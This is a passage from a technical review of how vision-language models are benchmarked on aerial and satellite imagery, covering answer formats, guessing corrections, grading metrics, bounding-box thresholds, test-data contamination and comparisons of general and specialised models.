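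A text-only test is more informative if the instructions require the model to choose an option even without an image and the results list refusals separately from wrong answers. If always giving the most common answer scores higher than the model does without images, the higher score is the better baseline for judging what the images add.

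## How does the answer format change the score?

Suppose an aerial image shows 50 cars and a model estimates 42. The format of the question determines whether this counts as correct.

| Format | Options or accepted range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact number | 50 | Wrong |
| Wrong options 20% and 40% away, as in GEOBench-VLM | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | Wrong, because 40 is closest |
| Wrong options more than 30% away, as in *OmniEarth* | 20, 50, 80, 110 | Right, because 50 is closest |
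| Free answer with 20% tolerance, as in RSHR-Bench | 40 to 60 | Right |

A model can therefore get very different counting scores even if it sees the same images and makes the same estimates.

### Correcting for guessing

Multiple-choice scores include lucky guesses. The standard correction assumes that a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses at random on the rest. With n options, its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/n. Solving for k gives

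k = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

where chance is 1/n. This is the same formula as the relative score from Chappuis and colleagues, with random guessing as the baseline. The best model that Danish and colleagues tested on GEOBench-VLM scored 41.7% with five options:

(0.417 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.27

A model that knew 27% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 41.7%. If the questions had four options, a model would need to know 22% of the answers to get the same score.

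The number of options can vary within a benchmark. Dang and colleagues say the multiple-choice questions in RSHR-Bench have options A to D, but their task list gives only A to C for questions that compare several regions. On the single-image version of that task, 12 of the 15 models that had the images scored between 30% and 34%. A score of 34% is slightly better than guessing if there are four options (12% after correcting for guessing), but almost exactly the chance level if there are three.

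Scores on different answer formats are hard to compare because the chance of guessing correctly varies. In *VLRS-Bench* (2026), a remote sensing benchmark, models averaged 52.6% on questions with one correct option and 47.5% on true/false questions. Although the two scores are similar, the true/false average is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The correction is only approximate, because models can often rule out some options. A model that always eliminates three wrong options out of five and guesses between the other two will score 50% on average. The formula lowers this to 37.5%, even though the model guessed on every question.

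Options can even give away the answer to a model that hasn't read the question. Zhang, Li and Fernando (2025), in *Mitigating Easy Option Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, found this in several benchmarks of everyday images and videos. The correct option usually matched the image better than the others did, so models could pick the best match. For an overhead image of an airport, for example, "runway" fits better than "vineyard", "ski slope" or "oil platform", whatever the question is. When the researchers replaced the wrong options with ones that fitted the image equally well, models that weren't shown the question scored close to chance.

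### Favourite letters

When models guess, they favour some answer letters over others. Dang and colleagues note that GeoLLaVA-8K heavily favours option A. It scored exactly 25.0% on seven of RSHR-Bench's nine perception tasks, the score it would get by always choosing A if each letter were correct equally often. Phi-3.5-Vision scored exactly 25.0% on six of the tasks, so it may also have favoured one letter.

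A model that tends to choose the same letter can appear to know answers it doesn't when the answer key is uneven. If A were correct for 40% of four-option questions, always choosing it would score 40%, and the correction for guessing would imply that the model knew a fifth of the answers.

Models' bias toward certain answer options is strongest when they are unsure. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that LLaVA-v1.5-13B spread its choices fairly evenly on easy questions but chose A almost three times as often as it should have on hard ones. It still favoured A when the options ran from D to A, so it preferred the letter rather than the first position. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), most models favoured A and C and avoided the last option, and the stronger models had a more consistent bias rather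 than a smaller one.

Zhang (2026), in *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions*, reversed the order of the answer options given to seven VLMs. This changed between 3.5% and 36% of the answers on most datasets, and 30% to 45% on MMMU, a set of academic exam questions. A common remedy is to ask each question several times, rotating the options so that each appears once in every position, and to average the results. Zhang found that this made answers less dependent on the order but raised accuracy only for some families of models.

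### Scores below chance

GPT-5 scored 10% on RSHR-Bench's shape questions, which is too low to be bad luck. The published percentages suggest that the task has 100 questions, and random guessing would score 10% or lower in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts.

The most likely cause is the answer format. A grading program may be written to accept a single letter but receive a sentence, a refusal or a reply cut off by the length limit before the answer. It can also extract the wrong answer from a valid reply. If the model writes "A white aircraft, so option C", a badly written program may take the first capital letter and record A. Occasionally a model actually tends to choose the wrong option, for example because the reference answers contain a systematic error. Checking the raw replies would show which of these happened.

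GeoLLaVA-8K scored zero on the two RSHR-Bench tasks that have several images per question. In Dang and colleagues' table, these are one of the comparison tasks and predicting the future, although their text says both involve comparing regions. They attribute the zeros to the model's tendency to choose A. Always choosing A would score zero only if A were never correct, so the model more probably couldn't handle several images at once and gave no usable answer. The two zeros lower its average on reasoning from 26.7% to 16.0%.

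The same model scored 0.0% on scene types in *OmniEarth*, where random guessing among six options would score 17%. It also scored 0.0 for captions, although other models earned a good part of their caption scores without seeing the image. It apparently produced no usable text, so these zeros don't show whether it can recognise scenes such as airports.

Ferret, a general model, scored below the 20% chance level in all four multiple-choice categories that Danish and colleagues report for GEOBench-VLM. Its lowest score was 11.7%, for identifying objects. They suggest that Ferret is better suited to locating regions than to naming object types. Difficulty naming objects could explain a score near 20%, but not one as low as 11.7%.

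In *DistortBench* (2026), a test on distorted images, Qwen2-VL 7B strongly preferred answer options C and D. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model had difficulty following the required response format.

### Asking the same question five times

Repeating a question, as Fu and colleagues do with their five wordings, makes it harder to succeed by luck. A model that guessed independently among four options each time would get all five right with a probability of

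(1/4)⁵ = 1/1,024 ≈ 0.1%

But a model's guesses aren't independent. If the options stay in the same order, a model that always chooses A will pass 25% of the questions. A model with a 90% chance of repeating its first guess on each of the four rewordings would still pass about 16% (0.25 × 0.9⁴). To make the guesses more independent, the benchmark would also have to shuffle the options.

Requiring five correct answers also penalises occasional slips. A model that gets each wording right 90% of the time, independently, would pass only 59% of the questions.

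Fu and colleagues don't explain how the five answers combine into a score. Many of the weaker models' scores are close to 25%, such as GeoChat's 24.5% on object attributes. Unless the models repeated their guesses, requiring all five answers to be correct would have put these scores near zero, so the published scores are probably averages over the wordings.

RSHR-Bench counts a short dialogue as correct only if every answer in it is right. GPT-5 got between 73% and 86% of the individual questions right, depending on the subject, but only 52.6% of the dialogues.

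Partial credit can reward selecting few options. *OmniEarth* gives half a point for an incomplete selection that contains no wrong options. If two of the four options are correct, a guesser who selects one at random averages 0.25 points, while one who picks at random among all 15 possible selections averages 0.13. *VLRS-Bench* also notes that models that select few options can collect partial credit, while those that select more risk getting nothing. The models it tested averaged 16.6% on these multiple-answer questions and 9.0% on fill-in-the-blank questions.

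### Wording and language

GEOBench-VLM also tested models with different prompts. Accuracy varied most for GPT-4o and InternVL2 and less for LLaVA-NeXT, EarthDial and SkySenseGPT. Low variance isn't always a good sign, because a model that always chooses A gets the same accuracy with every prompt.

A benchmark that reports only accuracy can also miss how often a model changes its answers when questions are reworded. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), rewording questions about breast density changed 37.6% of one model's answers but raised its accuracy by only 1.3 points. Across models, most changes were from one wrong answer to another.

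Rewording can also change how models rank. *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (2025) reports that one change of wording raised Ovis2-1B's accuracy by 21.0 points and lowered DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny's by 33.2. These are very small models, and the average change across all tasks ranged from 1.9 to 5.0 points, depending on the model.

Object localization is also sensitive to wording. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding* (2026), changing "a person" to "a human" changed the selected region in 17% of 263 images, even though the candidate regions were the same.

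For overhead images, the largest differences come from a test in nine languages. In *Beyond Vision*, a 2026 conference paper, Chen, Huang and colleagues asked two models to draw boxes around objects in drone images. They wrote an explicit and an implicit query for each of 873 test samples. Explicit queries describe how the object looks, while implicit ones require some reasoning, such as finding a vehicle making an illegal turn. The table shows the share of boxes with an IoU above 0.5.

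| Language and query | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| English, explicit | 59.6% | 5.8% |
| Chinese, explicit | 62.2% | 12.5% |
| German, explicit | 46.3% | 28.8% |
| Russian, explicit | 52.3% | 40.1% |
| Russian, implicit | 41.7% | 48.8% |

In English, Qwen's score is ten times InternVL's 5.8%, but InternVL is ahead on implicit queries in Russian. Chen and colleagues conclude that Qwen aligns language and images better. InternVL's low English score may instead be another format failure, for example because the model gave coordinates on a scale that the grading program didn't expect. It would be strange for InternVL to understand Russian so much better than English, and in *OmniEarth* it drew 53.1% of its boxes correctly for images with one prominent object.

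The table may also contain an error. The paper's text says InternVL's accuracy was below 5% in Russian and French, but these are its two best languages in the table.

### Removing the options

A test should be harder when a model has to write its own answer, because the model can't guess a letter or eliminate options. *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (2025) reports that removing the options lowered accuracy by 12 to 28 points. On questions about plant diseases, for example, the models averaged 52.0% in one multiple-choice version and 30.5% without options. If that version had four options, the correction for guessing would reduce 52.0% to 36%, so lucky guesses could explain most of the drop. Some of the rest may come from answers that described a disease correctly but didn't name it.

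On RSHR-Bench, by contrast, models seem to score higher without answer options. Dang and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the options and rewrite each question, and people reviewed the rewrites. On perception tasks, 13 of the 14 models tested with images on both versions scored higher without options.

| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 24.3 | 43.3 |
| VHM | 25.7 | 41.6 |
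| GPT-4o | 30.2 | 41.0 |
| GPT-5 | 24.5 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9 | 27.8 |
| Llama3-8B, no images | 25.3 | 26.0 |

The first column is the percentage of questions for which the model chose the right option. For the second, a model judge compared each answer with a reference text and scored it from 1 to 100. The judge's instructions are lenient. They allow synonyms, similar colours such as teal and blue-green, and counts that are off by 1 if the true number is 10 or less, or by about 20% if it is higher.

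The open-ended figures that Dang and colleagues call accuracies are probably averages of the judge's scores. They say an answer counts as correct if it scores at least 80, which would make each accuracy the percentage of answers that reach that score. Every model's multiple-choice score on the shape task is a whole percentage, as expected with 100 questions, but the open-ended scores on the same task include 42.9 and 40.5, which are impossible as percentages of 100 questions.

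The judge's instructions suggest a score of 30 to 60 for answers that are "largely incorrect", so InternVL2.5-8B could have averaged 43.3 without giving a single correct answer. Such an average also has no fixed chance level, so readers can't correct it for guessing and then compare it with the multiple-choice score.

EarthDial's scores on the five open-ended reasoning tasks average 58.5, but the table gives their average as 48.7. The scores for individual tasks are therefore a safer guide than the published averages.

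Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to last on perception when the answer options were removed. Its captions in the same benchmark also scored far below those of the OpenAI models. Some of its replies may have been empty or cut short, in which case the drop would have little to do with its ability to interpret images.

*What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, uses a fairer comparison. The model first answers without seeing the options. Another model, which doesn't see the video, then matches the answer to one of the original options, so both formats give a percentage of correct choices. If the model still scores higher when it sees the options, they helped it find the answer; otherwise, they only made its answers easier to grade.

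### How reliable is automatic grading?

The simplest way to grade short answers is to check for matching words. Zhou and colleagues describe a rule for answers of one or two words that accepts a prediction if it contains any word from the reference answer. If the reference is "parking lot", the rule accepts "a lot of trees". If the reference is "residential", the rule accepts "not residential" but rejects "houses".

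A model judge can avoid such mistakes, but people need to check its grading. Dang and colleagues don't report how often their judge agreed with people. They also identify the judge inconsistently, as GPT-4o in the main text and GPT-5 Thinking in the appendix. The judge receives only the question, the reference answer and the answer being graded, so it can't catch errors in the reference.

*SenseBench* (2026), which tests how well models describe the quality of remote sensing images, checks its judge against human scores. Two groups of three people independently scored descriptions from five models, and the paper reports that their scores agreed strongly with the judge's. This is encouraging for descriptions of blur or noise, but it isn't evidence that another judge can grade counts or positions. Average scores can also agree when errors on individual answers cancel out.

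Grading errors distort weak models' scores the most, relative to their true accuracy. Suppose a judge misgrades 7% of correct answers and 7% of wrong ones, in line with the overall error rate in BMRS, the test with visual puzzles. A model with a true accuracy of 10% would score 0.10 × 0.93 + 0.90 × 0.07 = 15.6%, with 6.3 points coming from wrong answers marked correct. A model with a true accuracy of 80% would score 75.8%.

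### Grading captions by their words

Many captions can describe the same image equally well. Older metrics nevertheless compare a caption with one or a few reference texts, word by word. BLEU counts how many of the caption's words, and sequences of words, also appear in the reference. Suppose the reference is "three white planes are parked beside the main terminal", and compare two captions:

- Wrong: "three white trucks are parked beside the main terminal"
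- Right: "three pale aircraft stand next to the terminal building"

| Matches with the reference | Wrong caption | Right caption |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 8 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Two-word sequences | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Three-word sequences | 4 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Four-word sequences | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| BLEU-1 | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.66 | 0 |

BLEU-1 uses only single words. BLEU-4 multiplies the four fractions and takes the fourth root, so a caption with no matching four-word sequence scores zero. The caption that mistakes planes for trucks scores much higher on both.

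CIDEr gives more weight to words and sequences that are rare across the reference captions. The weight includes the logarithm of the total number of images divided by the number whose references contain the word or sequence, so a word that appears in the references for every image has a weight of zero. CIDEr then measures how similar the caption's weighted list is to the reference's. Suppose that "are", "beside", "next", "to" and "the" have zero weight and all other words have equal weight. Counting only single words, the wrong caption shares five of its six remaining words with the reference and scores 0.83, while the correct caption shares two of six and scores 0.33. CIDEr ignores filler words, but it doesn't count "aircraft" as a match for "planes".

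GPT-5's results in RSHR-Bench fit this pattern. On a scale of 0 to 100, it scored 43.3 on BLEU-1, close behind GPT-4o, but only 1.6 on BLEU-4, below the much smaller Phi-3.5-Vision. Dang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 phrased its captions more freely. Its captions rarely shared four consecutive words with the references, even though a closely related model, GPT-5 Thinking, wrote those references.

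BLEU also penalizes captions shorter than the reference by multiplying their score by e^(1 − r/c), where r and c are the word counts of the reference and the caption. If the reference has 200 words and the caption 25, the factor is about 0.0009, so even a perfect match would score only 0.09 out of 100. RSHR-Bench's references are long, with an overall summary and descriptions of several parts of the image. Short captions may explain why Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.1 on BLEU-1, though Dang and colleagues attribute the score to a possible mismatch with the subject matter. InternVL2.5-8B's results also look unstable. It scored 11.0 on a subset of 1,000 images and 33.3 on all 3,913, while the scores of the other models in both tests hardly changed.

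The choice of metric can change which model ranks first. In *OmniEarth*, GPT-4o's captions scored highest on CIDEr, Claude Sonnet 4's on BLEU-4, and GLM-4.6V's on METEOR, which aligns the words of the generated and reference captions.

Some metrics match human judgement better than others. In earlier results on general image captions collected in *SPICE* (2016), BLEU-1 had almost no correlation with human ratings on one dataset (−0.17 and 0.05). On another, its correlation was 0.35, compared with 0.52 for METEOR. According to *From Show to Tell* (2021), a survey of image captioning, metrics designed for captions, such as CIDEr, usually agree with people better than those borrowed from translation, but careful human evaluation is arguably still best.

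### Boxes around small objects

The usual IoU threshold of 0.5 is the same for objects of every size. If a box has the right size but lies d pixels too far to one side of an object w pixels wide, then

IoU = (w − d) / (w + d)

This falls to 0.5 when d is a third of w, so the permitted error grows with the object's size. The table gives examples at 0.3 m per pixel.

| Object | Width | Largest sideways error |
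|---|---|---|
| Car | 6 pixels | 2 pixels (0.6 m) |
| Airliner | 120 pixels | 40 pixels (12 m) |
| Stadium | 800 pixels | 267 pixels (80 m) |

Someone who wants to outline buildings may need this proportional rule, but for finding vehicles it is far too strict.

Some answer formats make a correct box impossible for small objects. GeoChat gives positions in whole numbers from 0 to 100, so in an image 1,000 pixels wide and high, each step is 10 pixels. A car 15 pixels long and 6 wide, parallel to the edge of the image, is narrower than one step. The best box the model can write has an IoU of about 0.46, so it fails even if the model locates the car exactly.

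Fu and colleagues report results at three thresholds for images with one prominent object.

| Model | IoU above 0.25 | IoU above 0.5 | IoU above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.4% | 64.8% | 40.9% |
| EarthDial | 76.9% | 54.7% | 17.3% |
| GLM-4.6V | 73.9% | 60.2% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64.7% | 30.1% | 3.9% |

EarthDial is ahead of GLM-4.6V and almost level with Qwen3-VL-8B at the lowest threshold, but scores less than half as much as either at the highest. It finds about as many objects as they do but draws looser boxes. Gemini scores 30.1% at the usual threshold, but it roughly locates almost two thirds of the objects.

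Danish and colleagues tested models on GEOBench-VLM at thresholds of 0.25 and 0.5, and found that the ranking again depended on the threshold. At 0.5, GeoChat scored 11.5%, slightly ahead of SkySenseGPT at 10.8%. At 0.25, SkySenseGPT led by 32.2% to 21.0%. The models did worst on small and medium-sized objects. Reporting the distance in metres between the centres of the predicted and true boxes would help show how many of these objects the models missed entirely.

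## Have the models seen the test data, and do specialised models do better?

A specialised model can score well because its developers trained it on questions similar to the test questions. The map-based benchmark *RSVQA* has a low-resolution and a high-resolution set, and developers have trained models on one or both. The table combines accuracies collected by Zhou and colleagues with the training data listed in *Multimodal Large Language Models for Remote Sensing Image Understanding* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2026).

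| Model | Trained on | Low-resolution set | High-resolution set |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSGPT | Both sets | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| SkyEyeGPT | Both sets | 84.2% | 81.9% |
| GeoChat | Low-resolution set | 91.8% | 70.8% |
| VHM | Low-resolution set | 89.1% | 74.4% |

GeoChat scores 21 points lower and VHM 15 points lower on the set they didn't train on, while the other two models do about equally well on both sets. The developers may have tested on different subsets of the questions, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

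Training a model on a benchmark's official training questions is legitimate, but the resulting score is weak evidence of how well the model handles new kinds of questions. It also isn't a zero-shot score, which requires that the model had no training for the test. The zero-shot label is often used loosely. For example, Ma and colleagues list GeoChat's low-resolution test as zero-shot, although they also list that dataset among GeoChat's training sources.

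Contamination is a more serious problem. It means that test images, labels or questions were in the training data.

### How test images get into training data

Labelling overhead images is expensive, so researchers reuse the same collections. Zhou and colleagues count 17 vision-language datasets built on one of these, DOTA. GeoChat, VHM and SkySenseGPT all trained on DOTA images, and RSHR-Bench tests models on images from the same collection. GeoChat also trained on images from DIOR, another collection of labelled objects, and the grounding benchmark DIOR-RSVG takes its images from DIOR too.

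Overlap between training and test data is harder to spot when the same images are reused with new labels. EarthGPT was trained on AID, a scene-classification dataset, and the benchmark AID-multi consists of AID images with several labels each. A developer could truthfully say that a model was never trained on AID-multi and still be testing it on images from its training data. The same can happen with UCM, a land-use dataset whose images reappear in UCM-Captions.

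Official splits don't always keep test images out of the training data. *MMATR-X* (2026), which presents a model for radar and optical images, reports that its training data shares 160 images with the test set of SARDet-100K. The original source had duplicate images across its training and test sets, and two later datasets inherited them.

Companies rarely publish the web collections they train general models on, so outsiders can't check which test images those collections contain.

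Many benchmarks also come from the developers of a model that does well on them. LHRS-Bench was released with LHRS-Bot, and FIT-RSRC, a test of relations between objects, with SkySenseGPT. Fu and colleagues warn that this practice risks leaking test data. The practice continues with *Remote Sensing Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot Multi-Retrieval* (Hachnochi, Jaber and colleagues, 2026), which presents a Google image-search model and a new set of benchmarks on which it beats its rivals. Even if the training and test sets share no images, the same people choose which abilities to train and which to test.

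On FIT-RSRC, the SkySenseGPT paper reported 55.5% for its own model and at most 26.9% for four others. When Ma and colleagues retested three of those four, LLaVA-1.5 rose from 11.6% to 35.3%, TinyLLaVA from 26.9% to 41.8% and GeoChat from 21.9% to 37.0%. Most of the questions have four options, so LLaVA-1.5's original score was far below chance, and the first test probably failed to count many valid answers. SkySenseGPT had also been trained on data from the same source as the test.

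### Image, label, template or place

Suppose a model is asked how many aeroplanes are in a DOTA image of an airport, and the answer is 12. Four different things in its training data could help it answer correctly.

| In the training data | Example | What it can inflate |
|---|---|---|
| The image | The same picture captioned "a large airport" | Scene recognition and captions, but counting much less |
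| The label | The same picture with 12 aeroplanes marked | The score on this question, if the model remembers the number |
| The question template | "How many ___ are there?" about other images | Scores on questions with predictable answers or an unusual answer format |
| The area | Another picture of the same city | Scores on land use, building types and locations, and expectations for other regions |

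The two questions can be hard to separate. Zhou and colleagues describe benchmarks that replace a simple description of an object with one that requires reasoning, but keep the object and its bounding box. For example, "the white ship beside the pier" might become "the vessel that is ready to unload". A model trained on the first version may find the box without reasoning.

### The 2026 comparison of general and specialised models

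Ma and colleagues compared both kinds of model on eleven datasets covering five tasks: scene classification, labelling several things in one image, VQA, multiple-choice reasoning and grounding. For their own tests, they used published models without further training, gave them consistent instructions and extracted all the answers with the same procedure.

They also distinguish four situations that are easily confused:

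- **Strict zero-shot:** the model came out before the benchmark, and there is no known overlap.
- **No-adaptation inference:** the evaluators didn't train the model further, but it may have seen related data earlier.
- **Benchmark-aware evaluation:** the benchmark or related data were already available when the developers trained the model.
- **Transfer learning:** the model trained on data for a closely related task.

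They then rated the contamination risk of each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Overlap they identified | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| AID, WHU-RS19, EuroSAT | Some specialised models trained on these classification datasets | Medium to high |
| AID-multi | Its images come from AID | Medium to high |
| RSVQA-HR | Several specialised models trained on it | Medium to high |
| RSVG, DIOR-RSVG, VRSBench | Several models used their training data or close relatives | Medium to high |
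| FIT-RSRC | SkySenseGPT used related data; several other models are newer than the benchmark | Medium to high |
| XLRS-Bench | Some images come from public datasets; no known exposure of the answers | Medium |
| LHRS-Bench | None; its 108 images were collected separately from Google Earth | Low to medium |

These ratings describe possible exposure, not proven contamination. Even the lowest rating is only limited evidence that models haven't seen the test data, because the top three general models on LHRS-Bench all came out after the benchmark.

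The next table gives the best scores on nine of the datasets. Each grounding dataset has two rows because Ma and colleagues took many of the grounding scores from the paper on RSThinker, a specialised model.

| Benchmark | Best general model | Best specialised model | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHU-RS19 | InternVL3.5 and GLM-4.6V-Flash, 92.4% | GeoChat, 90.3% | Own tests |
| EuroSAT | GPT-4o, 56.8% | RS-LLaVA, 50.4% | Own tests |
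| RSVQA-HR | InternVL3.5, 73.3% | Falcon, 81.2% | Own tests |
| LHRS-Bench | GPT-4o, 67.8% | ZoomEarth, 64.1% | Own tests |
| FIT-RSRC | Qwen3-VL, 64.3% | Geo-R1, 53.3% | Own tests |
| VRSBench | Qwen3-VL, 53.3% | Geo-R1, 26.1% | Own tests |
| VRSBench | GLM-4.1V-Thinking, 63.8% | RSThinker, 90.4% | RSThinker paper |
| DIOR-RSVG | Qwen3-VL, 57.8% | Geo-R1, 35.6% | Own tests |
| DIOR-RSVG | GLM-4.1V-Thinking, 59.6% | RSThinker, 93.1% | RSThinker paper |
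| RSVG | GLM-4.6V-Flash, 23.1% | Geo-R1, 6.4% | Own tests |
| RSVG | GLM-4.1V-Thinking, 43.0% | RSThinker, 64.0% | RSThinker paper |
| XLRS-Bench | Qwen3-VL-235B, 51.1% | ScaleEarth, 57.4% | GeoEyes and ScaleEarth papers |

GLM-4.6V-Flash also beat GeoChat on the other two datasets, by 72.8% to 68.7% on AID and 66.0% to 41.1% on AID-multi. Earlier papers had reported much higher scores for specialised models, including 92.3% on AID for SkySenseGPT, a model Ma and colleagues did not retest.

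They conclude that specialised models do best on grounding, RSVQA-HR and XLRS-Bench, while general models match or beat them elsewhere. The evidence that specialised models do best on those three is weaker than it looks.

General models lead in every grounding test that Ma and colleagues ran themselves. Specialised models lead only in the figures they borrowed, which differ sharply from other published results. SkySenseGPT scores 60.8% on DIOR-RSVG in the RSThinker figures but 12.9% in the survey by Zhou and colleagues. GeoChat scores 56.3% on VRSBench in the RSThinker figures but 11.5% in the survey. Zhou and colleagues point out that models can use different coordinate scales, which may explain gaps this large.

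Specialised training probably helps with grounding, though. Several teams report high scores, and the two specialised models that Ma and colleagues tested were not the strongest. But the benefit varies by dataset. RSCoVLM, another specialised model, scores 84.6% on DIOR-RSVG, 53.8% on RSVG and 29.4% on the high-resolution dataset AVVG. Harder images may explain part of that drop.

Falcon's lead on RSVQA-HR was measured on 1,056 yes/no questions and is too large to be due to chance. But Falcon trained on 67 public datasets, and the benchmark's answers are easy to predict. On XLRS-Bench, the scores come from papers that present their own specialised models, and much of GeoEyes's gain came from zooming in.

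Ma and colleagues tested only one commercial model themselves, GPT-4o, from 2024. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the best general models of late 2026.

### Two more benchmarks

General models have a clearer lead in *OmniEarth*. The best general model beats the best specialised model that can write answers on 26 of the 28 tasks. EarthDial, a specialised model, wins the other two, which involve outlining a described object. Model size doesn't explain much of this lead. Qwen3-VL-8B, with 8 billion parameters, beats the 4-billion-parameter EarthDial on 25 tasks and loses on the three segmentation tasks.

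Specialised and open general models score much closer together on RSHR-Bench. On multiple-choice perception questions, Dang and colleagues report scores of 24.5% to 28.1% for specialised models and 23.1% to 28.0% for open general ones. Chance is about 25%, so neither group does well enough for a useful comparison. On reasoning, EarthDial scores 37.1%, higher than six of the seven open general models, but the four commercial models score between 45.5% and 53.4%.

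GeoChat was trained on images from DOTA and FAIR1M, two of the datasets RSHR-Bench draws on, yet it scored only 25.9% on perception. Training on a benchmark's source images evidently helps little if the questions are new and resizing has removed the objects.

### Why specialised models fall behind

Contamination would raise a model's scores, so it could explain some of the cases where specialised models outscore general ones, and some of the reverse if the general models had seen the test data. Contamination of the specialised models can't explain why they score lower. Comparing *OmniEarth* scores on the previously unpublished Jilin-1 images with scores on the reused public images would help to test whether contamination affected the results.

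A better explanation for many of the losses is that the specialised models started from older general ones. GeoChat was built from LLaVA-1.5 and GeoLLaVA-8K from a model in the LLaVA-1.6 family, so the tests by Ma and colleagues allow a rough comparison of models before and after specialisation.

| Model | RSVQA-HR | LHRS-Bench | FIT-RSRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 51.7% | 36.9% | 35.3% |
| GeoChat | 68.7% | 37.2% | 37.0% |
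| LLaVA-1.6 | 66.9% | 44.3% | 48.3% |
| GeoLLaVA-8K | 67.4% | 35.1% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 70.1% | 64.1% | 64.3% |

GeoChat gained 17 points on RSVQA-HR, whose questions resemble some of its training data, but less than 2 points on the other two benchmarks. Qwen3-VL beats it by 27 points on each of those two. Better general models have therefore raised scores on these two benchmarks far more than GeoChat's training on satellite images did.

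Results for GeoLLaVA-8K also suggest that narrow training can damage a model. It scored 22 points lower than LLaVA-1.6 on FIT-RSRC, although the LLaVA-1.6 version tested may not be the exact one GeoLLaVA-8K was built from. When Ma and colleagues prompted it for the bounding box of a swimming pool, it answered "A". It was trained on about 81,000 question-answer pairs for very large images, and apparently learned to give a letter whatever the question. This is consistent with Fu and colleagues' suspicion about repeated templates.

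Other low scores may come from an unfamiliar answer format rather than lost knowledge. Falcon got 81.2% on RSVQA-HR but only 8.2% on FIT-RSRC, far below chance. In *OmniEarth*, GeoChat, VHM, SkySenseGPT and both versions of EarthDial all scored between 14.5% and 15.6% on relative position, while the general models scored at least 74.6%. Scores this close together suggest that the five models kept giving the same default answer.

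General models have trouble with formats too. Kosmos-2 located a chimney only when special markers surrounded the description, and omitting the full stop made the result worse. Adding one worked example to the prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy on EuroSAT from 56.7% to 72.4%. Clearer instructions may therefore be enough for some models that seem to need specialised training.

Specialised training can still help when it starts from a good model. MLRS and EO-Jev each beat a general model of similar size by about 11 points on GEOBench-VLM. A specialised model is most promising when the task resembles its training, such as drawing boxes around the same kinds of objects. For varied questions, a recent general model is usually the safer choice.

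### New images, hidden answers and separate regions

The simplest remedy is to use new images, as *CHOICE* did with its own collection and *OmniEarth* did with unpublished Jilin-1 images. This works best for models trained before the benchmark came out, because developers can include the published images in later training sets, deliberately or not. Even a new image may show a place that appears in older images the model was trained on.

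Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) designed *ChatEarthBench* to avoid overlap between training and test data. They compared the datasets used by existing models and chose sources that those models had not used. The benchmark has 112,000 image-text pairs in ten datasets, covering three types of image data and four tasks: short captions, detailed captions, VQA and labelling several things in one image. They tested 11 models, some general and some specialised.

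Yuan and colleagues say that the evaluated models had not seen these datasets. This is easier to check for specialised models with published training lists than for general models with undisclosed training data. A new dataset can also reuse old images. The name of one part, ChatFLAIR#2, suggests that its images come from FLAIR #2, an existing collection of French aerial images.

The *ChatEarthBench* project page also promises an evaluation server, which can keep the correct answers hidden and grade developers' submissions. This prevents models from training on the answers, but they may still have trained on the images. Developers can also submit many versions and keep the best, which gradually fits a model to the test. Limiting submissions reduces this problem.

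Splitting the data by region, with each city or country entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, avoids testing a model on places it was trained on. Suppose a developer instead cuts a large scene into tiles and randomly assigns 80% of them to training. A test tile away from the edge has eight neighbours, and the probability that none of them is in the training set is about 0.2⁸, or one in 400,000. Almost every test tile therefore borders a training tile with the same building style, season and sensor.

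Medical imaging has a similar problem. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) cites an audit of a tissue-image benchmark whose training and test sets share no patients. But every hospital site in the test set also appears in the training set, so a model could benefit from having learned how a particular hospital's images look.

A split by region has limits too. A lower score in the held-out region may only mean that its scenes are harder. If a general model's training data is unknown, nobody can be sure that any region is new to it. Overlap between training and test regions is also sometimes appropriate. A model meant to map crops in one country every year should train on that country, and the fairest test may be a later year.

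### Has anyone measured contamination directly?

No one seems to have directly measured yet whether VLMs have seen the test images in Earth observation benchmarks. Ma et al. and Zhou et al. infer the risk from release dates and lists of datasets, not from a search of the training images. The closest example is *MMATR-X*, though its model doesn't answer questions. Removing the 160 test images that were also in the training data lowered the model's detection score by only 0.1 points. Having seen those images may have hardly helped, or they may just have been a small part of the test set.

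*FineVision* (2025) compares training images for general VLMs with those in 66 public test sets by converting each image into a list of numbers and measuring how similar the lists are. It also examines the effect of removing the matches, but the published dataset still includes them because similarity alone doesn't prove contamination.

*20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that 0.19% of one training collection overlapped with at least one of 62 benchmarks. Even a share this small could include several entire benchmarks, since in a collection of 100 million documents it would be 190,000 documents. The share of test items that appear in the training data would be more informative.

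The amount of overlap found also depends heavily on the model used to compare images. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, Xu (2026) searched a public collection of medical images for close matches to images in the SLAKE benchmark. Xu found matches for 19.8% of the test images with one comparison model, but only 4.2% with another. Xu treats the matches as evidence of a shared source, not as proof that individual images are duplicates.

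Visual similarity is probably even less reliable for satellite images. Two wheat fields 100 km apart can look almost identical, and the same field looks very different in summer and winter. Coordinates and dates would settle many of these cases, but as *MMATR-X* notes, many benchmarks don't publish them for each image.

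## How often do models describe things that are not in the image?

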